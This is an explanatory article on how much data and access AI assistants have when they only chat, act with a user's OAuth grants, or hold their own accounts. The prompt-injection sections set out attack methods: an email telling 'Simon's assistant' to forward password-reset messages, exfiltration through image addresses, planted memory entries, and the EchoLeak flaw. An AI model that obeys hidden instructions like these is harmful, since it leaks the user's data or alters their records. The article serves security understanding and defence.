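# What AI assistants can reach: chat-only answering, acting with the user's access, and agents with their own accounts

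## What decides which data and accounts an assistant can reach

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text in reply. The model cannot open a file, send an email or change a figure in a company's books on its own. Other software does those things when the model's output calls for them, and only in systems where it has been given access. A firm that deploys an assistant therefore has to decide what access to give it, and there are three common options. The assistant can work only with what people type or paste into a chat, use the access of the person it is helping, or have its own account, much as a new employee would.

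Whether an assistant only answers in chat, acts with the user's access, or has its own accounts determines which data it can read and what it can change. It also determines who has to grant permission, whose name appears in the logs, and how much an attacker gains by misleading the assistant. Most of the relevant ideas are decades older than language models, and anyone who has logged in to a website has encountered them.

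### What happens when someone logs in

Priya manages client relationships at a fictional firm. She logs in to the firm's file store with a username and password and sees her folders.

The username identifies an *account*, a named identity within one system to which permissions and log entries are tied. The password is a *credential*, meaning anything that proves the right to use an account. Keys and access tokens can also be credentials. A service issues an access token to an application with limits written into it. A session cookie can be a credential too. A website stores it in the browser so that the user doesn't have to enter the password on every page. Checking the credential is *authentication*. Deciding what the account may then do is *authorization*, and each thing it may do, such as reading a file or changing it, is a *permission*.

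The meaning of "credential" varies a little. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word only for the record that binds an identity to a means of proof, so a password alone would not count. But a looser sense is common, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, counts keys and tokens as credentials.

Authentication and authorization are separate, but they are easy to confuse because a login screen seems to do both at once. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* describes an airline reservation agent who may make and cancel bookings for passengers he can name, and a boarding agent who may also print the whole passenger list. Both have logged in, but only the boarding agent is authorized to print the list, because the airline doesn't want reservation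 agents handing it out.

The same paper describes a model of protection that still applies. Each thing that needs protecting has a wall around it, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor has. The guard checks only for a match, so if Priya's assistant presents Priya's password, he can't tell it from Priya. Many programs use a fixed string called an API key in place of a password, and NIST notes that any person or program that gets hold of the key can use it.

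Which account an assistant uses affects blame as well as access. Saltzer and Schroeder call whatever receives authorizations a "principal" and describe it as the system's "unit of accountability". When Priya and her assistant share one account, the log records both their actions under the same name, so nobody reading it later can tell which of them deleted the folder.

Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "domain" for the set of objects that a principal can directly access at a given moment. This is close to what *reach* means for an assistant, which is the data it can read and the operations it can carry out, whether or not the task needs them. A list of files doesn't fully describe reach, because permissions can change. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could get at a file, one must also check whether he can change who has access to it, and whether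 he can change who may change that. If Priya can share folders with outsiders, an assistant with her full access may be able to do so too.

*Least privilege* is the rule that, in its 1975 wording, every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, which can only affect what the program can reach. Another reason was that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine, because fewer could have done it. NIST's definition explicitly includes "processes acting on behalf of users", which covers AI assistants.

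Least privilege is harder to apply to an assistant than to a payroll program, which opens the same tables every month, so an administrator can list them in advance. When Priya tells an assistant to sort out a dispute with a supplier, nobody can predict everything it will need to open. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

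### Three modes and the question that separates them

An assistant's *mode* is the arrangement that decides whose access it uses. In chat-only answering it uses nobody's: it has no route into the firm's systems and works with what the conversation contains. In the second mode it acts with the user's access, either through a token that Priya has granted or inside a browser where she has already signed in. In the third, an administrator creates an account for the agent and grants permissions to that account, and the firm's systems log the agent under its own name. ("Agent" is the usual word for an assistant that takes actions, often several in a row, with limited supervision.)

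A product's appearance is a poor guide to its mode. A chat window linked to Priya's mailbox is no longer chat-only, even if it looks the same on screen. Which software holds the credential also matters little for identifying the mode. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, covers designs in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and makes the calls, so the agent never receives a reusable secret. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but if the credentials are Priya's, the assistant is still acting with her access.

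An assistant's mode is separate from how capable its model is, though people often confuse the two. The same model can be used in all three modes. Even a mediocre model with Priya's login can delete every file that she can, which a more capable model can't do if it is limited to chat. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the model from the configured agent (its instructions, tools and credentials) and from the authority that a person has delegated to the agent. It places most identity-related weaknesses in the configured agent, where an attacker can steal credentials or abuse tools without changing the model.

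NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authorization may still gain rights nobody meant it to have, by exploiting a software flaw or finding an orphaned credential left in a file. A more capable model is presumably better at this. The mode is still the right place to start, because it determines what access people granted, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within that access.

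People also confuse whether an agent is supervised with whose access it uses. Ping Identity, a vendor of login and access-control software, treats supervision as a separate attribute and calls an agent "attended" if a person is interacting with it in real time and "unattended" otherwise. One of its examples, an assistant in the sidebar of a company application, acts on behalf of a user and can run either way. Priya could watch an agent with its own account go through a task step by step, or leave one with her login running all night. The confusion is understandable because supervision and the use of a person's access tend to go together in practice. Ping Identity's "digital employee", which has its own identity, works unattended. Srinivas (2025) observes in *An Identity Security taxonomy for Agentic AI* that an agent on someone's laptop usually has that person nearby, whereas one in a remote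 data centre is probably working alone, though he adds that this is not always true.

Published classifications mostly cut along other lines, so their labels don't translate directly into modes:

- A piece that the vendor Wing Security contributed to The Hacker News sorts agents by owner: personal agents belong to one employee, third-party agents to a software supplier, and organizational agents to the firm, which shares them between teams. Personal agents typically have the user's access. A third-party agent could be in any of the three modes.
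- *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), an academic survey, sorts by identity. Its user-level and agent-level identities line up fairly well with the second and third modes. Its task-level identity, a short-lived one for a single job, has no counterpart among the modes.
- Srinivas sorts by how the agent interacts with other software, where it runs, and whether it works for an employee, for the company internally or in a product that faces customers.

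Ping Identity's division between agents that act under the user's identity and agents that have their own comes closest, but it doesn't cover assistants that only chat. Booth and colleagues deliberately exclude both chat-only assistants and retrieval systems, which look up documents and add them to the model's input. Excluding chat-only assistants makes sense in a project about agents' identities, but excluding retrieval systems is harder to justify when the question is what an assistant can reach, since a system that looks things up in a firm's files must be reading them with somebody's permissions.

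### Text that the assistant mistakes for an instruction

*Prompt injection* is the main reason to worry that an assistant won't do what its user wants. The term refers to text in the material an assistant reads that it wrongly follows as an instruction. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, explains the mechanism in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Priya's request, the assistant's standing instructions and the email it is reading all reach the model as one long sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes (no relation to access tokens). The model can't reliably weigh instructions by their source, so the assistant may follow an instruction contained in the email.

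Willison gives the example of an email that greets "Simon's assistant", claims that Simon wants his password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address, and asks the assistant to delete them from the inbox afterwards. The attacker only needs to know Simon's email address and doesn't have to break into anything.

He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker forbids. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the maker, but the victim of a prompt injection is the user. Developers who confuse the two tend to conclude, wrongly, that prompt injection isn't their problem.

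Willison's condition for data theft has three parts: the assistant has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker could have written, and it has some way to send information out. If an assistant meets all three, an attacker can, in his words, "easily trick it" into handing over the data. The assistant can send information out by email, by loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen text, or by showing a link for the user to click. One of his examples is a single tool that combined all three parts, a connector between assistants and the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could open pull requests, which gave the private material a way out.

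Willison gives no success rates, and "easily" is his judgement, but he lists fourteen cases in commercial products between April 2023 and February 2025, from ChatGPT to Slack, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which suggests that the third part is the easiest to remove after the fact. Willison was still adding to his collection of posts on the combination in 2026, by which time it had reached thirty.

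Authorization checks are little help here, as a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows. According to Auth0, another identity vendor, the assistant was allowed to read the user's files in two Microsoft storage services and to send data to Microsoft's own web domains. The attack used exactly those permissions to get data out. Auth0 notes that "every individual action was authorized," but no check considered why the assistant was moving data from one place to the other. Microsoft patched the flaw in June 2025, before anyone had exploited it on a large scale.

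Some vendors sell filters that try to recognise malicious text, and Willison is scornful of those who advertise that theirs catch 95% of attacks. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made twenty attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, because a good filter may stop a whole family of attempts at once, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures.

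The condition covers only theft, but an assistant can do other kinds of harm. If it reads a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details and has permission to edit the ledger, it can make the change even if it cannot send data outside the firm. Security guidance that Enterprise Security Tech summarises describes similar scenarios, in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments or modify contracts without anything unusual appearing in the audit logs.

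### The disputed invoice

A supplier emails Priya that an invoice is wrong. She has to find the invoice and related papers, reply to the supplier, and correct the ledger. This routine job involves all three parts of Willison's condition because the firm's files are private, the supplier's email comes from outside, and the reply goes back out. An assistant that did the whole job alone would combine all three, whichever account it used.

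Suppose Priya can open 12,000 files in her firm's systems, and the task needs 40 of them. The firm also has an account for an AI agent, which can open 3,000 files. Priya can open 2,000 of those, which leaves 1,000 open to the agent but not to her, and 10,000 open to her but not to the agent. The 1,000 are a problem because Priya might get at them just by asking the agent. Security engineers call a program that mistakenly lets others use its access a confused deputy.

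When Priya grants an assistant a token, it comes with a *scope*, a written limit that might let the assistant read mail but not send it. S is the set of files that the scope covers. The symbol ∩ means overlap, so U ∩ S is the set of files that Priya can open and the scope covers.

| Arrangement | Reach | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | What Priya types, pastes or uploads | None until she supplies them |
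| A token from Priya with scope S | U ∩ S | Depends on S, at most 12,000 |
| Priya's own login | U | 12,000 |
| The agent's own account | A | 3,000 |
| The agent's account, but only for files that Priya can open too | U ∩ A | 2,000 |

Priya must have access to all 40 files, or she could not do the job herself. Whether the agent's account can reach them all depends on how carefully someone set it up.

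Ranking the arrangements by these counts alone would be a mistake, because one salary file may matter more than a thousand delivery notes. The counts also cover only reading. To finish the job, a person or the assistant needs permission to message the supplier and permission to change a ledger entry, and a system can grant or withhold each separately, however many files can be read.

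## Assistants that only answer in a chat

Priya can get help with the disputed invoice without anyone giving the assistant access to the firm's systems. She pastes the invoice and the supplier's email into a chat window and asks what went wrong. The assistant can't look up related documents or access the ledger. But the provider, the company that runs the assistant, now has a copy of the invoice, and much of the risk of using a chat-only assistant comes from such copies.

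### What the assistant has to work with

A language model doesn't remember one reply when it writes the next. Each time Priya sends a message, the provider's software assembles a fresh input for the model, which is all the assistant has to go on apart from its training. The input can contain:

- the provider's instructions, a standing text about how to behave that users don't normally see
- the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits
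- whatever Priya has pasted or uploaded, including parts she may not have looked at, such as a second sheet in a workbook or white text on a white page
- saved memory, meaning short notes about her that carry over between chats, and in some products passages from her past chats
- search results, if the provider's software looks something up on the web

Nothing on this list requires permission to access Priya's mailbox, file store or ledger. But the chat account has its own login, and anyone who gets into it can read the history. After a year of pasting, Priya's history may hold both client contracts and notes about a colleague's salary, which the firm keeps in separate systems with separate permissions.

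### One invoice out of forty files

Priya can open 12,000 files. The job needs 40 of them, and she has pasted one into the chat. The assistant notices that the totals in the supplier's email and on the invoice don't match, and drafts a reply. It can't tell which total is right, because the order and the delivery note are among the 39 files it hasn't seen. A good assistant would ask for them instead of guessing.

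Priya finds the delivery note herself, fixes the draft, copies it into her mail program and sends it. Then she opens the ledger and types in the correction. The mail log and the ledger log both list Priya, which is accurate because she did both things, and neither includes the assistant.

If an attacker wrote the supplier's email and hid an instruction in it (the prompt injection described earlier), the assistant could give away only what its input contains: the invoice, the email, and any memory or past chats. It can't access the other 11,999 files, except for any that Priya pasted earlier. But finding and pasting forty files is slow and tedious, and the obvious shortcut is to upload the whole folder, which leaves the provider with far more than one invoice.

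### What the provider keeps

When Priya deletes a chat, she is asking the provider to delete it. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes what normally happens next for each of its products. The right-hand columns show how two court orders, explained below, affected each product.

| OpenAI product | Normal deletion | 2025 order to keep deleted chats | Sample of 20 million chats |
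|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Leaves the account at once, and OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Covered | Included |
| ChatGPT Team (later Business) | Within 30 days for deleted or unsaved chats | Covered | Excluded |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu | The customer's administrators set how long chats last; deleted ones go within 30 days | Not covered | Excluded |
| API, for developers | Leaves the logs after 30 days | Covered | Excluded |
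| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs the text | Not covered | Excluded |

OpenAI doesn't train its models on business customers' data by default. Consumers control this in their settings, and OpenAI refers to "opt-outs", which implies that training is on until the user turns it off. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a note that the assistant saved to memory from it.

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to set aside and keep any output logs it would normally have deleted. The order applied even when the user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it, according to *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), an overview by the law firm Katten.

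The two sides eventually agreed to end the preservation order. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI's general duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to keep saving new logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the publishers had listed. So OpenAI may well have kept a chat that someone in Chicago deleted in June 2025 even after the order ended, but it was free to erase the same chat from Paris. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data.

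That order only required OpenAI to keep chats. A separate dispute in the same case decided which ones the publishers would see. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that by July the publishers were asking for 120 million and OpenAI was offering 20 million with personal details removed. The publishers accepted the 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search those chats itself and hand over only the ones that involved the publishers' work, but Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

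OpenAI had compared its users to people recorded on secret wiretaps. Stein disagreed, because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their text voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep it. That reasoning seems to cover most of what people paste into a chat.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the 20 million chats as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The judges treated the sample's small size, relative to the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI holds, as one of the safeguards for users. Any particular chat is unlikely to be in the sample, but a frequent user is much more likely to have at least one there. If the pool held 20 billion chats, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and a person with 500 chats in the pool had a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, of having at least one in the sample.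 With a pool of 50 billion, the chance is about 18%. The removal of names and the court's limits on who may read the logs probably protect that person more than the sampling does.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

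OpenAI may not have kept everything it was ordered to keep. In a July 2026 request for sanctions, the publishers suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that it went on deleting logs after the May 2025 order, including some already chosen for the sample. They also allege that OpenAI had 78 million searchable, de-identified chats while telling the court that it could not practically search its logs. OpenAI denies violating the order or misrepresenting what it could search, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). If the publishers are right, some users' deleted chats were in fact erased while OpenAI was telling those users that the court was forcing it to keep them, and users had no way to check either side's account.

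The orders did not cover chats on a firm's Enterprise plan, but they did cover work chats that an employee of the same firm had on a personal Plus account, and the firm might never have known. If Priya's own firm ended up in court with the supplier, it might have to keep her chats about the invoice and hand them over. Katten notes that US courts generally treat chat logs like other stored records, and that a person who can log in and export a chat history probably controls it for legal purposes.

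### Shared links and leaks

Users also expose chats themselves, usually by accident. ChatGPT's share function creates a public web page with a copy of a conversation, and for a while in 2025 it offered an option to let search engines find the page. Users had to choose this option, and a notice warned them about search results (Fortune, 2025). Google still indexed more than 4,500 conversations, some of them highly personal. OpenAI removed the option on July 31, 2025. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as saying the option gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

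Some people who shared those conversations presumably wanted an audience, so it is unknown how many were made public by mistake. Many more chats were shared than were found through Google. One researcher later collected about 100,000 of them, according to *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS.

About a year later the same thing happened to Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Reddit users found more than 200 shared conversations through search engines. Business Standard's *Why publicly shared AI chats can become privacy nightmare for enterprises* lists company documents, performance reviews and API keys among the contents. Anthropic had used a robots.txt file, which asks search engines not to fetch certain pages, but a search engine can still list an address it finds on another site without fetching the page. The pages lacked a "noindex" mark, which tells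 a search engine to leave a page out of its results.

Anthropic's defence was that nobody can guess the links and that they become discoverable only if people share them. That is true, but International Business Times' *Hundreds of Shared Claude AI Conversations Found Publicly Searchable Online* points out that the share option told users "anyone with the link" could view the chat and didn't mention search engines. Ravindra Baviskar of the security firm Sophos, speaking to Business Standard, blamed design and default settings, not user error. He seems right about Claude. The ChatGPT case suggests that a warning isn't enough, since users there had one. Keeping shared pages out of search engines by default would help more than better wording, though anyone with the link could still pass it on.

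Chats can leak without any action by the user. Early in 2026 an independent researcher found an exposed database belonging to Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) gives the researcher's own count as 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. 404 Media saw emails supporting the story, and its *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* traces the exposure to a wrong configuration of Google Firebase, a storage service. The messages included questions about suicide methods.

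In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs, in an open storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed any malicious access. The Chat & Ask AI case is more instructive, because a user could have picked a model from a company with careful security and still had their chats exposed by the app they used to reach it.

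### Data that leaves through an image or a link

A chat window often displays the assistant's text as formatted output, including pictures. To show a picture, the user's browser requests it from a web address, and whoever runs the server at that address can read the full address. An attacker can therefore get data out of an assistant that cannot send anything itself, by getting it to include the data in the address of a picture on the attacker's server.

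Suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction in white text to end the answer with an image from a certain address, and to add the bank details from the conversation to the end of that address. Priya copies the email into the chat without seeing the instruction. If the assistant follows it, the reply contains an image whose address includes the bank details, her browser requests the image, and the attacker reads the details in the server's log. Priya may notice only a broken picture. A link works the same way, but only if she clicks it. An address can easily hold an account number, though not a whole contract.

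Willison's list of such thefts begins with ChatGPT in April 2023. The developer Roman Samoilenko showed that a web page could slip extra text into whatever a visitor copied from it. When the visitor pasted it into ChatGPT, the extra text made the assistant add an image whose address carried data from the chat. The victim had not connected any accounts or granted any permissions.

Providers can stop this by having the chat window load images only from servers they trust, or only from addresses the assistant didn't write. These measures work whether or not the model follows the hidden instruction, so they are more dependable than training the model to ignore it. But every version of the product needs them, and a provider that fixes the website can overlook the phone or desktop app.

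### False entries in memory

With memory turned on, a hidden instruction can affect later conversations. The supplier's email might contain an instruction to remember a new bank account for the supplier. If the assistant saves this and Priya asks three weeks later where to send the payment, it may give her the attacker's account number. The email isn't in the new conversation, so she has little reason to connect it with the answer.

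In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger combined a false memory with the image trick. He made a web page that caused ChatGPT's Mac app to save an instruction to its memory. From then on, the app sent the text of the user's conversations to his server inside image addresses, in both the original chat and new ones. OpenAI changed the app so that it could no longer send data this way. Rehberger pointed out that a web page or document could still plant memories, so the bank-account version of the attack would still be possible.

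Users can read and delete saved notes, and can turn memory off. A user who reads the notes is more likely to catch a strange instruction than a plausible false fact. A note such as "The supplier changed banks in March" looks like something Priya might have told the assistant herself.

### Where answering shades into acting

Some features of chat products, most commonly web search, make it harder to say that the assistant only answers. If Priya asks whether the supplier has moved offices and the assistant looks it up, the provider's software sends a query and fetches pages. That is an action, but the assistant is still chat-only because the software uses the provider's own access, which for public pages is the same as any other visitor's. A search can still reveal information, because the search engine receives the query and the owner of each page sees the exact address requested. It also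 gives the assistant text written by strangers, any of whom could have hidden an instruction in it.

If Priya pastes a private link, however, the link can work as a credential, because many file stores open a folder to anyone who has its link. When the provider's software opens the link, the assistant reads the folder with access that Priya gave it, even though she never saw a permission screen. Some links also trigger an action when opened, such as confirming an order.

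Code is similar. Several assistants can write a program and run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer that the provider operates. Priya exports the ledger to a spreadsheet, uploads it, and gets back a corrected version. The assistant has acted, but only on a copy on the provider's machine, so the firm's ledger stays wrong until she corrects it. If the sandbox can connect to the internet and Priya pastes in a key to the accounting system, the program can change the real ledger. The assistant is then acting with her access, even though she is still using the same chat window.

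In the hardest case, the supplier's email is a fake that asks for payment to a new bank account. The assistant drafts a friendly reply accepting the change, and Priya sends it and updates the ledger by hand. All the access was hers, so by the test of whose access was used, the assistant didn't act, but it would be odd to say that it had no part in the loss. Chat-only answering puts a person between a bad suggestion and the ledger, which helps a lot if she phones the supplier to check. If she has got used to copying corrections across without reading them, the assistant can in effect change whatever she can, only more slowly. The ledger log would show only Priya's name, so the firm would need her chat history to find out where the account number came from. That gives the firm a reason to keep chats it might otherwise want deleted.

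## Connected apps: access the user grants app by app

Priya can connect the assistant to the systems where the firm keeps its files instead of pasting forty of them into a chat. Most of these links, or *connectors*, use OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to their account without sharing their password. Priya grants access to each system separately, so the assistant may be able to read her files but have no access to her mail. It acts with her access, within the limits of each grant.

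### How an OAuth grant works

Suppose Priya connects the assistant to the firm's file store:

1. She clicks "Connect" in the assistant's settings. The assistant's software sends her browser to the file store's own website, along with the app's identity and the scopes it wants.
2. She signs in there as usual, so only the file store receives her password.
3. The file store shows her which app is asking and what the scopes would allow, and she accepts or refuses.
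4. If she accepts, the file store sends her browser back to the assistant with a short-lived code that works only once.
5. The provider's server sends this code to the file store, with proof that it belongs to the app that started the process. In return it gets an access token and often a refresh token.
6. From then on, the assistant's software attaches the access token to each request it makes.

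Using a code keeps the token out of Priya's browser. The code does pass through the browser and could end up in the history or in a log, but anyone who found it there would lack the proof needed to exchange it for the token.

The provider doesn't learn Priya's password, but it does learn the contents of any file the assistant opens, because the text becomes part of a chat that the provider stores like any other. The file store's operator learns that Priya uses this assistant and can log the app's name next to hers, though that usually identifies only the product, not the particular agent or task. The operator can't tell why the assistant opened a file. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, the service treats every action that a scope permits as equally valid, whether the request came from Priya or from a hidden instruction.

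Access tokens commonly last about an hour. When one expires, the provider uses the refresh token to get another without involving Priya. Refresh tokens can last for months, and some last until somebody revokes them, so a grant she made for one invoice in March may still work in September.

Priya can end the grant on the file store's page of connected apps, and an administrator can usually do it for her. The refresh token then stops working, but an access token the provider already holds may keep working until it expires, because many services don't check each token against a list of revoked ones. Removing the connector in the assistant's settings is less reliable, since the provider might delete its own copy of the tokens without asking the file store to revoke them. Neither step erases what the assistant has already read.

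### What a scope covers

These are some of the scopes that an assistant can request for mail and files:

| Scope | Service | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Gmail | Read every message, but not send, change or delete any |
| gmail.send | Gmail | Send messages, but not read any |
| Mail.Read | Microsoft 365 | Read the user's mailbox |
| Mail.Send | Microsoft 365 | Send mail as the user |
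| drive.readonly | Google Drive | Read every file the user can open |
| drive.file | Google Drive | Read and change only files that the user picks or the app created |
| Files.Read.All | Microsoft 365 | Read every file the user can open |

Both services separate reading mail from sending it, but neither has a scope for messages from one supplier.

When a user grants an app Files.Read.All, Microsoft calls the permission *delegated*. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) explains that delegated permissions cover only what that user may access, so the "All" doesn't extend to everybody's files. Microsoft's *application* permissions work without a signed-in user, can cover the whole organization and typically need an administrator's consent.

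A delegated permission therefore gives the assistant only the overlap between what the user can access and what the scope allows, U ∩ S. If the scope is "read all files", the assistant can read all 12,000 of her files. If the file store offers a scope for a single folder, and someone has put the papers on the dispute in one folder, the assistant can read only those 40. The wider scope covers 299 unneeded files for every file the task needs.

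The file store normally checks Priya's permissions at each request, so if the firm removes her from a project, the assistant loses access to the project's files too. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a saved result can remain available after access to its source ends. Some assistants keep copies or indexes of connected files.

With this narrow grant, the assistant can't see the delivery note if it's in the warehouse's folder instead, and may conclude that it doesn't exist. Priya would have to notice and add it. Many services don't offer folder scopes, though some have something similar. In Microsoft Teams, for instance, a person who owns two teams can give an app access to only one.

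To have the assistant do the whole job, Priya also connects her mail and the ledger. The assistant finds the supplier's email, compares the order, the invoice and the delivery note, and drafts a reply. It can send the reply only if she granted a scope for sending, and correct the ledger only if she granted one for editing entries. Otherwise she does those steps herself, as with a chat-only assistant. Either way, both logs list Priya's account, perhaps with the app's name beside it when the assistant did the work.

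### Why grants are wider than tasks

An OAuth scope covers a type of operation, such as sending mail, but usually doesn't specify details such as the recipient. Developers have to choose a connector's scopes before they know what people will use it for, and requesting everything at the start is easier than interrupting users later. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports that when users connected Gmail or Slack to ChatGPT or Claude in late 2025, they approved a preset list of permissions once, and later calls went through without further confirmation.

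They checked nine of these connectors against the smallest set of scopes that would support the actions each one offered. Three requested no more than they needed. The other six were too broad:

| Connector | Operations allowed by the requested scopes | Operations allowed by the smallest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT with Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT with Notion | 32 | 13 |
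| ChatGPT with Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude with Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude with Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT presented its Gmail connector as read-only, but the permissions it requested also allowed changing and deleting emails. The assistant may have had no tool for deleting emails, but anyone who stole its access token could have deleted them. The providers may have since narrowed the permissions they request.

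The problem is older than AI assistants. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding by Dimova and colleagues that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request unnecessary scopes. Users often can't check whether an app needs the permissions it requests. Longo and colleagues looked at more than 8,000 Microsoft 365 apps and found both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They tried three ways of installing a Wikipedia app, and only one showed any information about permissions.

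### Computing a smaller grant

MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, tries to work out the smallest grant for each task. The assistant first submits a plan, meaning a list of the operations it intends to carry out. MiniScope looks up which scopes permit each operation and chooses the cheapest combination that covers them all. In symbols, let x_v be 1 if the grant includes scope v and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope minimises

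Σ cost(v) · x_v

on the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each operation in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. Suppose a plan has two operations. One scope permits both of them, along with 48 others, so it costs 50. Two narrower scopes permit one each and cost 10 and 15. MiniScope picks the narrower pair, at a total cost of 25.

MiniScope then asks the user to allow these scopes once, for the session, or always. It keeps the user's real credentials and blocks any call that the granted scopes don't cover. In one example, a user asks the assistant to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The assistant needs only read access to read the email, but it then revises its plan, and MiniScope asks for permission to send and delete. The user can refuse if they wonder why a reply requires deleting anything.

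Zhu and colleagues tested the system on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. The system added 1–6% to the running time. For comparison, they gave language models the same plans and asked them to choose the scopes. Commercial models, including GPT-5, found the smallest grant in 70–83% of cases, and open models in 20–34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests led to a confirmation prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Users who saw a prompt on half of their requests would probably start clicking "allow" without reading, which would undo much of the benefit.

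MiniScope also can't stop misuse within a granted scope. If Priya has allowed the assistant to send mail, a hidden instruction can still make it send a document to the wrong person.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) uses the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish to examine a further difficulty with defining "smallest". An app can use either of two scopes to read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One permits 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. The other is read-only but permits 565 operations across 27 services. Each scope permits operations that the other doesn't, so someone worried about damage should choose the read-only scope, and someone worried about leaks might choose the one that reaches fewer services. MiniScope's cost formula would pick the first because it permits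 fewer operations.

Xu finds no single smallest grant for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface through which apps reach Microsoft 365 data, but for only 3.2% of tasks built from Google's tables. The tasks were generated from the tables, so the rate in everyday use could be quite different. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That would help an administrator more than it would help Priya, who is trying to sort out an invoice.

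*Beyond OAuth* proposes replacing broad scopes with permission for the exact operations a request implies, including details such as the recipient. It reports that its system, PAuth, allowed every legitimate task in its tests and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious, because a request in ordinary language can be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. "Sort out the dispute", for example, leaves unclear whether the assistant may offer a refund. The paper also argues that researchers should measure how often such systems refuse legitimate actions and how much work they make for users, as well as how many attacks they stop.

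### Microsoft 365 Copilot and overshared files

A firm normally turns on Microsoft 365 Copilot for its employees, so they don't connect it to each app themselves. Copilot uses Microsoft Graph to search only what the employee can already access, including mail, chats, calendars and files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's two storage services. It doesn't give the employee any new permissions.

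But Priya can open far more files than she has ever looked at. Someone in personnel may have shared a salary spreadsheet with "everyone in the firm" years ago because that was the quickest way to get it to two colleagues. Priya has been able to open it ever since, but she didn't know it existed, and it would have been hard to find by browsing. When she asks Copilot what the firm spends on staff for her client, it may find the spreadsheet in seconds and quote from it.

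Priya's permissions were too broad before Copilot arrived, but the difficulty of searching had prevented most of the consequences. S now covers nearly everything, so the only real limit is U. The firm can reduce U by removing old sharing links and closing sites that are open to all staff. That would also limit the damage if someone stole her password, so it would be worth doing even without an assistant.

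### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw mentioned earlier, in January 2025. An attacker could use it to steal data by emailing an employee. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attacker didn't need an account at the firm, only the employee's email address.

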